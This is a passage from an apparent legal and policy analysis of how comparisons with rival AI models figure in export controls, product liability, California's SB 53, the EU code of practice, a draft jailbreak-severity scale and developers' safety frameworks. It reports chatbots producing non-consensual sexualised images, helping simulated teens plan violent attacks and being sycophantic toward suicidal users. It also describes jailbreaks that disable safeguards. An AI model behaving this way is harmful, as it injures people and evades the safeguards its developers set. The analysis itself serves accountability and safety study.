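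In June, the futility argument was therefore a strong objection to controlling the outputs in Amazon's report, but a much weaker one to controlling the full abilities of Mythos 5.

### Export controls as a way to discipline companies

In October 2026, an interviewer asked Emil Michael about another use for export controls, and he agreed that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and also handles relations with AI companies for the White House's new AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology.

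Michael presented the Fable case as evidence that the government would act. He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government found that someone had jailbroken it, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. He added that people could count on the administration to act urgently if there was "a real issue".

On a charitable reading, Michael meant that the government needs a fast way to stop a company that won't deal with a dangerous product. The United States had no general licensing system for advanced models, and R Street noted that an executive order issued shortly before the Fable letter had ruled out mandatory licensing. Export controls may have been the quickest legal tool available.

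But if officials use a control to make a company cooperate, its success doesn't depend much on whether similar models are available elsewhere. Anthropic lost customers and revenue when Fable 5 went offline, whether or not foreigners could get the same outputs from Kimi K2.7. A control can therefore fail completely to keep a capability from foreign users and still put strong pressure on its target.

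Using export controls to make a company more cooperative is a problem under the Act, which allows controls only to the extent necessary to protect national security, further US foreign policy or meet international obligations. Cooperation could serve one of those purposes if the company's model is dangerous, but it is not a sufficient purpose on its own. Officials who want to rely on the Act should be able to say which capability they are keeping from whom, and why those people can't easily get it elsewhere.

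## Comparisons with rival products in product-safety law

Export-control officials consider whether foreigners could get an equivalent item elsewhere, while a court in a product-liability case decides whether the maker should have built its own product more safely. Rivals' products are relevant to both questions, but an equally hazardous rival product helps a developer much less in court than in an argument about export controls.

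### Safer designs and industry custom

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Someone who claims that a chatbot should have refused a request therefore usually has to describe a version that would have refused.

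A plaintiff can use a rival product to describe a safer design. If a competitor sold a chatbot that did much the same job at a similar cost with fewer hazardous outputs, the defendant will struggle to argue that nobody could have built one. But according to the Restatement's commentary, an expert can also show that a safer design was practicable even if no manufacturer had adopted it.

A plaintiff who shows that a rival model produces harmful outputs less often must still prove that the safer design is reasonable overall. Suppose an image service gets 100,000 requests a month to sexualise a photo of a real person without consent, and complies with 80% of them. With a rival's filter it would comply with 5%, which would prevent 75,000 images. If the filter also wrongly blocked 1% of 10 million harmless edits, users would lose 100,000 edits, which most jurors would probably accept. If it blocked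 30%, users would lose 3 million, and the decision would be harder. Both versions of the filter would score the same on a test that contains only harmful requests.

The plaintiff must also show that the safer design would have prevented this particular injury. An average result across thousands of test prompts is only weak evidence of that, especially if the injury followed months of conversation and the test used single questions.

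Many families have sued in California, where the rules favor plaintiffs somewhat more. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a plaintiff can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or show that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which is harder when a rival product is safer.

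Defendants often point to industry custom. The leading case is The T.J. Hooper (1932), in which two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, although reliable sets were cheap. Judge Learned Hand accepted that custom is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but he held the owners liable anyway because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The Restatement similarly treats industry practice as relevant but not conclusive in judging a product's design.

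A developer that tells a jury "everyone's model does this" is offering some evidence of reasonable care, but the jury can find that the whole industry was careless. The same statement is a much stronger argument against a proposed restriction, because misusers can switch to a carelessly designed model as easily as to a careful one. One equally capable model that misusers can easily reach may be enough to make a restriction futile, whereas a defense based on industry custom requires most of the industry to behave alike, and one safer competitor can seriously weaken it.

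In the earlier example of 1,000 misusers, withdrawing model M would have prevented only 15 of 100 harms. That is a serious argument against withdrawing M, but it would be strange if it left the other 85 victims with no claim against M's developer. The makers of the substitute models could say the same about their own victims, so nobody would have to pay. A company could still argue that a particular user would have done the same harm with another chatbot. It would need evidence about that user, and courts are generally reluctant to excuse someone who caused a harm just because somebody else might have caused it instead.

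### Grok's sexualised images

The Grok dispute produced the clearest published comparison between one company's hazardous outputs and its rivals'. In early January 2026, Grok was creating and publishing sexualised images of people on X, including minors in minimal clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). France called the content clearly illegal. According to the Arizona Daily Star, India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done to stop such images or risk losing legal immunity.

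Early evidence was about Grok alone. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images made by Grok and found that 53% contained people in minimal attire, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini. These figures show that the problem was large, but not how often Grok refused, since refused requests leave no image to count, or whether a rival would have refused more.

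X then announced curbs, which Reuters tested in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to put the people pictured in sexualised or humiliating poses and told it that those people had not consented. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. In 17 of the 45 mid-January cases in which Grok complied, reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person.

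The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that Grok improved. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. The Independent noted that Reuters could not tell whether changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness caused the fall.

The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Reuters did not say how many prompts each rival received or which versions it tested. If each rival refused all 55 of the first prompts, its true compliance rate is probably no higher than about 5%. If each received only five prompts and refused them all, the rate could be as high as 45%. But a system that complied as often as Grok would refuse all five only about once in 5,000 such tests. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Grok was worse on these requests, though it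 is a poor guide to how much worse.

xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the reply "Legacy Media Lies" and did not address its detailed questions. That leaves several reasonable objections unmade. The rivals may also refuse harmless edits of people in swimwear, for instance, which Reuters did not test. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their rates say nothing about how Grok handled the requests most likely to break American criminal law.

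The test supports a claim that a safer design was feasible, because three large companies were already selling chatbots that declined. But the refusals could have come from safety training or a classifier, so they do little to support the class action's claim that filtering Grok's training data would have stopped the images.

xAI has also compared Grok with its rivals in its marketing. It presented Grok as more open and edgy than chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to the Arizona Daily Star. xAI might use this to argue that customers knew they were getting fewer restrictions. That argument fits the people in the photographs badly, because many of them had never chosen to use Grok.

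Regulators may not need to compare a product with its rivals. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on January 26, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was still conducting its own when Reuters published its report on February 3. A British lawyer told Reuters that xAI could face large fines if it had not properly policed its tools. A company can fail that standard even if all its competitors do too, although the rivals' refusals would make it harder for xAI to argue that better policing was impossible.

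### Lawsuits over self-harm and violence

NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI companies had faced more than 30 lawsuits, most of them about ChatGPT, over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. The reported claims mostly compare ChatGPT with what OpenAI could have done, or had done before, not with rivals' test results.

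Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes their claim that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The complaint mainly compares ChatGPT with itself, arguing that OpenAI had taught it to refuse requests for copyrighted material and could have done the same for conversations about suicide. This avoids any dispute about whether a rival's technology would have worked in ChatGPT. But the copyright refusals are weaker evidence of feasibility than they may seem, because a request for a copyrighted book is easier to spot than a suicidal teenager who says he is writing a story.

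Plaintiffs in a group of later suits come closer to comparing a product with its rivals. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarised the alternatives the plaintiffs called feasible for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. They included ending conversations about self-harm, better crisis escalation and "effective guardrails deployed elsewhere". The last compares GPT-4o with other products, but it is an allegation, not a measured rate. To prove it, the plaintiffs would need to identify those products and show that their guardrails work in long, emotional conversations like those in these cases.

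*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic and to keep users engaged, and that this design led to Alice Carrier's death. The obvious alternative design is a less flattering chatbot. A rival's refusal rate would be fairly poor evidence about that alternative, because a chatbot can refuse every direct request for suicide methods and still encourage someone's despair.

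In another case, the family of a man named Sam, who died of an overdose, relies on how ChatGPT itself changed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, their complaint says the chatbot at first refused to answer his questions about drugs. If OpenAI had already sold a version that refused, it can hardly argue that such a version was impossible, though it could argue that the earlier version was worse in other ways. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available. That is relevant to whether ChatGPT needs to be restricted today, but it does not answer the claim that the version Sam used contributed to his death.

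Companies often respond to bad results by saying they have since fixed the problem. In federal court, plaintiffs generally can't use a defendant's later repairs to prove that the earlier product was defective, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Most federal courts don't apply this rule to changes that other companies make, so a jury may hear about a rival's new safeguard but not about the defendant's own.

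The suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, depend partly on a different kind of comparison. In seven suits filed in San Francisco in April, families call the attack a foreseeable result of OpenAI's design choices, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. They also claim that OpenAI's safety team urged its leaders to alert the Canadian police, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. OpenAI told Global News that it has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools for violence and has worked to strengthen its safeguards. It had earlier said that the shooter's banned account showed no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

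For that claim, the useful comparison is how readily other companies report dangerous users, which cannot be measured by prompting their models. Meta has said it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about potential school attacks. That figure does not show that OpenAI reported too little, because Meta also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which have billions of users. A fair comparison would show what each company did with similarly alarming conversations.

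Florida's suit against OpenAI in June, the first by a state, alleges that the company failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and marketed it as safe. The state does not need to compare ChatGPT with rival products to prove this. Advertising a product as safe for children is misleading if it is not, even if every competing product is worse.

None of these claims has yet established that a chatbot's design was defective. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed, but that ruling only allowed the family to try to prove them.

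### A test of ten chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, and CNN published the side-by-side test most relevant to the violence cases. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as teenagers on ten chatbots. They used 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. In each scenario, two messages hinted at violent intentions and two asked for practical help, such as where to buy a gun. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers sent each request for practical help to each chatbot twice, for 720 answers in total, or 72 per chatbot.

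Perplexity helped in 100% of cases and Meta AI in 97%, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Claude did best, but it withheld practical help in only 49 of 72 cases (68%). It discouraged the user in 76% of cases, including at least six in which it did not refuse.

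With 72 answers, ChatGPT's 61% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers came from only 18 scenarios, and a chatbot that helps with one question in a scenario will probably help with the next. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is too wide to be explained by this uncertainty, but a court should not put much weight on differences of about ten points.

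CCDH drew almost exactly the conclusion a plaintiff would want. Hart reported in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* that CCDH said Claude's refusals showed "effective safety mechanisms clearly exist" and asked why other companies had not adopted them. The claim is reasonable, but the question assumes that the mechanisms have few drawbacks, which the test could not show because every simulated user was a would-be attacker. Claude refused to say where to buy a fixed-blade knife in Dublin after earlier questions about revenge and school stabbings. It would help to know how often Claude also refuses people who ask about crime news and then where to buy a kitchen knife.

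Snapchat's My AI may be better evidence for a plaintiff suing OpenAI than Claude is. My AI refused in more than half of cases, yet Gizmodo describes it as merely a wrapper around ChatGPT. If both products used the same model, the difference in refusals came from Snapchat's instructions or filters, which OpenAI could presumably have copied without retraining the model. A court would need to confirm which models each service was running and consider that Snapchat may be able to accept more refusals from a casual chatbot than OpenAI can from a general assistant.

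The companies mostly replied that the results were out of date. Google said the test used an older model that no longer powered Gemini. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Meta and Microsoft also reported improvements, while Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. CCDH itself wondered whether Claude would do as well in a new test, because Anthropic had since weakened a longstanding safety pledge.

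For a lawsuit, an old version is often the right one to test. A person injured in December 2025 needs evidence about the product on sale that month, so these results could become more useful to a court even after they are out of date for someone choosing a chatbot. But the researchers used accounts in which they posed as teenagers, and a chatbot may respond differently to an adult with months of saved conversations, as many of the people in these cases had.

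Users could also have found much of what the chatbots supplied, such as school maps and information on gun shops, with a short web search. A developer could fairly say that the marginal risk of a single answer was small. The plaintiffs' better argument is that the chatbot helped right after the user described wanting to hurt people, information a map website would not have had.

### California's exclusion for public information

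Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by specifying in law which comparisons count. California did so in SB 53, which it enacted in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks when they release new models, and report serious safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model evading its developer's or user's control, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

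The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation ...", according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi all fit that description, so a developer can't use the exclusion by showing that another chatbot gives the same answer, even if the other model is free, foreign or open-weight.

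An amendment published by the New York State Senate copies the exclusion almost word for word. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent. The exclusion probably applies if its developer finds the same instructions in a public textbook, but it does not apply if the developer finds them only by asking three rival models. The best evidence is therefore the public source, with proof that anyone can get it and a close comparison of its contents with the model's output.

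The phrase "substantially similar form" will be hard to apply to some model outputs. For example, a model might combine facts from twenty papers into one set of instructions, correct the errors and explain the steps that experts leave out. Those instructions would not be public even though every fact in them was. The results of Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial suggest that this kind of help can matter a great deal. A developer could reply that the law requires only that the information be accessible, not that it be easy to find or understand.

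Another difficulty is that people post chatbots' answers online. If someone publishes a model's instructions on a website, a developer might argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model, and the text does not clearly rule this out. A regulator could answer that the information still came from a foundation model, which would better fit the legislators' wording.

The exclusion also covers only information, so a developer can't rely on it when a model breaks into a power company's network by itself, even if a hacking manual describes the same methods. Most of the Grok and chatbot disputes fall outside the law anyway, because no single incident injured more than 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage. The exclusion only narrows the risks that this law covers, so it doesn't give a company a defence against a negligence suit.

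### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU lets companies rely on other models, but only on models they know well. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

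A company that signs can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, which the code calls a safe reference model. It must do this separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has its report.
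- The company has enough insight into its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The second condition rules out most rivals. Under the code, a company counts as having enough insight into a model if the model is its own or if it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters. Anthropic would not have that information for GPT-5.5. An open-weight model is more likely to qualify because anyone can inspect its parameters, but its developer may not have published enough about its training.

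The first condition is surprisingly easy for old models to meet. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, so if it was on the EU market, it could meet that condition without any safety assessment. The third condition should prevent most abuse of this, since a company would have to explain why CAISI's poor results for DeepSeek's models were not a good reason for concern.

The new model must then meet its own criteria. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. The company must also know of no difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could materially increase the risk, and it must allow a safety margin for what it does not know.

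A low score caused by refusals probably would not count, because the code requires testers to work hard at elicitation. This requirement prevents a company from adding a strict filter to a much more capable model and then reporting that the model's abilities had not grown.

A company that meets all these conditions can skip evaluation by independent outside testers, and it need not give other outside researchers free access to the model to study that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report. In some cases it need not publish a summary. It must still do its own assessment of the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is valid. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the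 work it skipped.

The code also contains a much looser comparison, which exempts a company from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The open model does not have to be safe, and the company does not have to know how its developer built it. That makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the code does not specify whether "less capable" means overall or on each hazard, so a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at biology could lose protection it needs.

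Rivals can also add to a company's duties. A serious incident involving a similar model, including another company's, may be a reason to update the safety report. The code also often calls for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and it defines best practice as what developers generally accept. A company that only matches its competitors may therefore fall short, much as the tug owners did in The T.J. Hooper.

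### The same evidence under each rule

| Rule | Comparison that counts | Most useful evidence | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US design-defect law | A safer design, whether or not a rival sells it | A rival's lower rate in similar use, the feature responsible and its cost | Helps a plaintiff prove a defect |
| SB 53's exclusion | A public source that is not a foundation model | The source itself, with substantially similar information | Takes the risk outside the law's definition |
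| EU "similarly safe or safer" rule | A reference model that the company knows well | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and design details for both models | Removes some outside testing and reporting |
| EU exemption for model theft | A more capable open-weight model | A comparison of capabilities | Removes the duty to protect the weights |

Anthropic's reproduction test of June 2026 would have achieved very little under any of these rules. All eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration were foundation models, so none could have helped under SB 53. Public records of the known flaws in Amazon's test code might have helped, but they are a different kind of evidence. Under the EU rule, Anthropic probably could not have used OpenAI's or Moonshot's models as references because it did not know enough about them. It could have used its own Opus 4.8 if that model had been through the full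 assessment, but Fable 5 would almost certainly have failed the benchmark condition for cyber risk because it was built on a model much better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

In a lawsuit over an attack, the test might have helped Anthropic argue that the same code was easy to get and that its own model made no difference to the victim. It would not have shown that Fable 5's safeguards were reasonable. Better evidence for that would have been how rarely they failed and how much making them stricter would have hindered legitimate users.

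## Safety thresholds that move when rivals release models

Under California's SB 53, a developer can't show that dangerous information is already public by pointing to another AI model, but developers' own safety rules often allow that comparison. Under those rules, each new release can change what counts as dangerous, so behaviour that was unacceptable one year may be routine the next.

### Scoring a jailbreak

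During the June dispute over Fable 5, there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic outlined a scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a fuller draft in early July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

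Under the draft, which Anthropic calls an early one, assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

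Assessors first score capability gain by comparing the jailbroken model with widely available tools, such as scanners, fuzzers, public attack toolkits and weaker AI models. If the jailbreak adds nothing to these, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is. The top score for capability gain is 4, for outputs that match an expert's work or greatly speed experts up. A jailbreak that produces many false alarms scores lower, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work.

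If there is some capability gain, assessors score the other three axes and add the four scores together. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero for breadth. One that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, can get zero.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't fix it soon, but they may never lower it. The draft is unclear about whether they can also raise the level of a jailbreak that stopped at zero because its first few outputs were harmless.

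Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples at both ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in popular logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so if a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic explains that the level changes "because the baseline moved", even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

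Log4Shell is a favourable example for a moving baseline because, since 2021, attackers have gained tools that find the flaw, but defenders have also learned about it and repaired many of the affected systems. Only the repairs reduced the danger. When a rival releases a model that can find unknown flaws, attackers may gain that ability on the first day, before anyone has repaired anything. Jailbreaking a similar model would then add less to what attackers can already do, as happened with Log4Shell, even though the danger would be no lower.

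### What Fable 5 is meant to block

Anthropic makes a similar comparison in Fable 5's safeguard classifiers. It aims to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws "not easily found by other widely available models". It treats requests to find flaws that other models or tools can already find as lower risk. It expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.

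A classifier can't easily apply this rule, because it has to act before anyone knows which flaw the model will find or whether other models would have found it. The rule also gives Anthropic a reason to loosen the block whenever a rival releases a model that is better at finding flaws.

Most of Fable 5's other cyber restrictions do not depend on rivals. Anthropic aims to block ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and data theft regardless of what other models will do. It also blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The moving baseline therefore applies mainly to finding flaws, where defenders benefit most from access.

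### Reactions to the scale

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, called the four axes a reasonable start but objected that the companies whose models are being scored would own the scoring system. This raises the same doubts as software vendors grading their own flaws. The writer would prefer an industry body such as OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He is a founding member of that project, so he is not neutral, but Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among its founders.

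He also argued that the scale leaves out where a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Security teams had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies decided what to fix first using CVSS base scores, which don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The government has since replaced that approach.

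A CJS level can fall as soon as somebody releases another model, whereas a flaw's base CVSS score is meant to stay the same over time. Anyone who quotes a CJS level should therefore give its date and the tools the assessors compared. As of early December 2026, it seems that no final version of the scale has appeared and no other developer has formally committed to using it.

### Clauses about rivals' releases

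Developers' safety frameworks are mostly voluntary policies that set out which capabilities would require stronger protections. Some frameworks let a developer weaken those protections in response to a competitor's actions.

The clearest clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It applies when another leading developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

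- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it came out.

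The condition would stop developers with this clause from repeatedly undercutting one another, but the least careful developer would still set the floor for everyone. Suppose every developer except one adopted the clause, and that one released a badly protected model. The others could all weaken their safeguards until they were just better than the careless company's, and if its safeguards got worse, they could weaken theirs again. Each company would also have to show that it was "more protective" using the kind of comparison that is easy to get wrong.

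Under another part of the framework, whenever OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the public evidence about those models' safeguards. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the formal clause, which would have required a public statement. It might have had grounds to try, since GLM-5.3 combined strong hacking ability with safeguards that anyone can remove. Instead, OpenAI's most visible decisions in 2026 added precautions. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training and promised a revised framework. The company was still applying the existing framework on September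 1, when it rated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, which required stronger safeguards, according to *Path to Astra*.

The clause also has limited legal effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish under it, but OpenAI designated a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for that purpose. The framework's section on accepting remaining risks makes no allowance for rivals' releases. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards under the voluntary clause, it would still have to meet the framework's terms.

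Anthropic used to have a similar clause. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

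Anthropic doesn't seem to have formally invoked that clause before it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and moved away from hard commitments. Time reported that the new version committed the company to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts, and to delaying development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A close competitor can therefore be a reason not to delay.

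Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The policy also provides for regular risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is meant to be candid in these reports when a model poses a serious absolute risk but adds little marginal risk. This candor is useful because a developer that reported only marginal risk could make a dangerous model look harmless. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the reports but worried that other companies would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

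Google DeepMind included a more general condition in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. The company didn't specify how many organisations would have to refuse, or how far it could then depart from the protocols. For biological and similar weapons, however, DeepMind's threshold compares a model's effects with a "baseline without generative AI", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluator METR. A rival's chatbot should not change that baseline.

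Meta put the comparison with rivals in the threshold itself, so it did not need a separate clause about them. METR's December 2025 survey quotes Meta as defining its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under a literal reading, neither of two models with the same ability would meet that test. Meta could then decide that its model had not reached the threshold, without announcing an exception or showing that its safeguards were better than the rival's. Meta's lower thresholds depend on uplift instead, so the model might still need some protections. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta seems to have publicly relied on a rival's release to weaken a safeguard, but a test like Meta's would make this hard for outsiders to detect.

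### How small increases add up

Baseline drift is the rise in accepted risk when each release is judged only against the releases before it. Suppose a developer accepts any model that is no more than 5% riskier than the last one, and ten releases in a row each use the full allowance. The accepted risk is then

1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63

times its original level, a rise of 63%. Nobody ever approved a 63% increase. If three companies each make ten such releases, always comparing with the latest model from any of them, the accepted risk is more than four times its original level.

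Ordinary testing would probably miss such a small increase between releases. If the original model gives harmful answers to 10% of test requests and the next one to 10.5%, testers would need about 58,000 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, they would report that the two models were about equally safe, and they could honestly report the same after every release. By the tenth release, the rate would be 16.3%, and about 450 requests per model would be enough to detect the difference from the original.

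A new model can be safer than the last one, so drift isn't inevitable. But a rule that allows small increases in risk favors upward drift unless it also requires developers to keep any improvements. The CJS scale has a version of this problem because it counts weaker AI models as existing tools. When Anthropic releases a model, that model's public abilities can reduce the measured severity of a jailbreak in its successor.

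There is a good case for letting the baseline move anyway. If every attacker can already find a certain flaw with a free tool, a developer that stops its own model from finding it does little to hinder attackers and prevents defenders from using that model to find and repair the flaw. A fixed baseline would eventually require strict safeguards on abilities as ordinary as a search engine. Those safeguards would burden legitimate users and take up effort that developers might have put into controlling something new.

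However, each developer can use the others' releases to justify its own, just as each of the two companies in the earlier example could truthfully say that acting alone would do little. The moving baseline makes this problem permanent, because a model that perhaps should never have been released becomes part of the evidence for releasing the next one.

The argument for moving a safety threshold when rivals release models is strongest for a capability that is already widely available and that defenders need, such as finding known flaws. It is much weaker for a capability that only two or three hosted models have, because their developers could still restrict it together.

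### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Since 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed medical devices onto the market by comparing them with earlier devices. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer usually has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Once the FDA clears the new device, it can serve as the predicate for another.

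Clearing a medical device by comparing it with one already on the market makes sense for small improvements to a well-understood product, because a slightly better syringe should not need a large clinical trial. But the differences can accumulate over successive comparisons. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had largely abandoned. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

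Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse is a similar case. Heneghan and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately depended on two products, from 1985 and 1996. The maker of the 1996 product withdrew it in 1999 over safety problems, but devices that had used it as a predicate stayed on the market and became predicates themselves. A manufacturer's voluntary withdrawal does not automatically invalidate the clearances that relied on its device.

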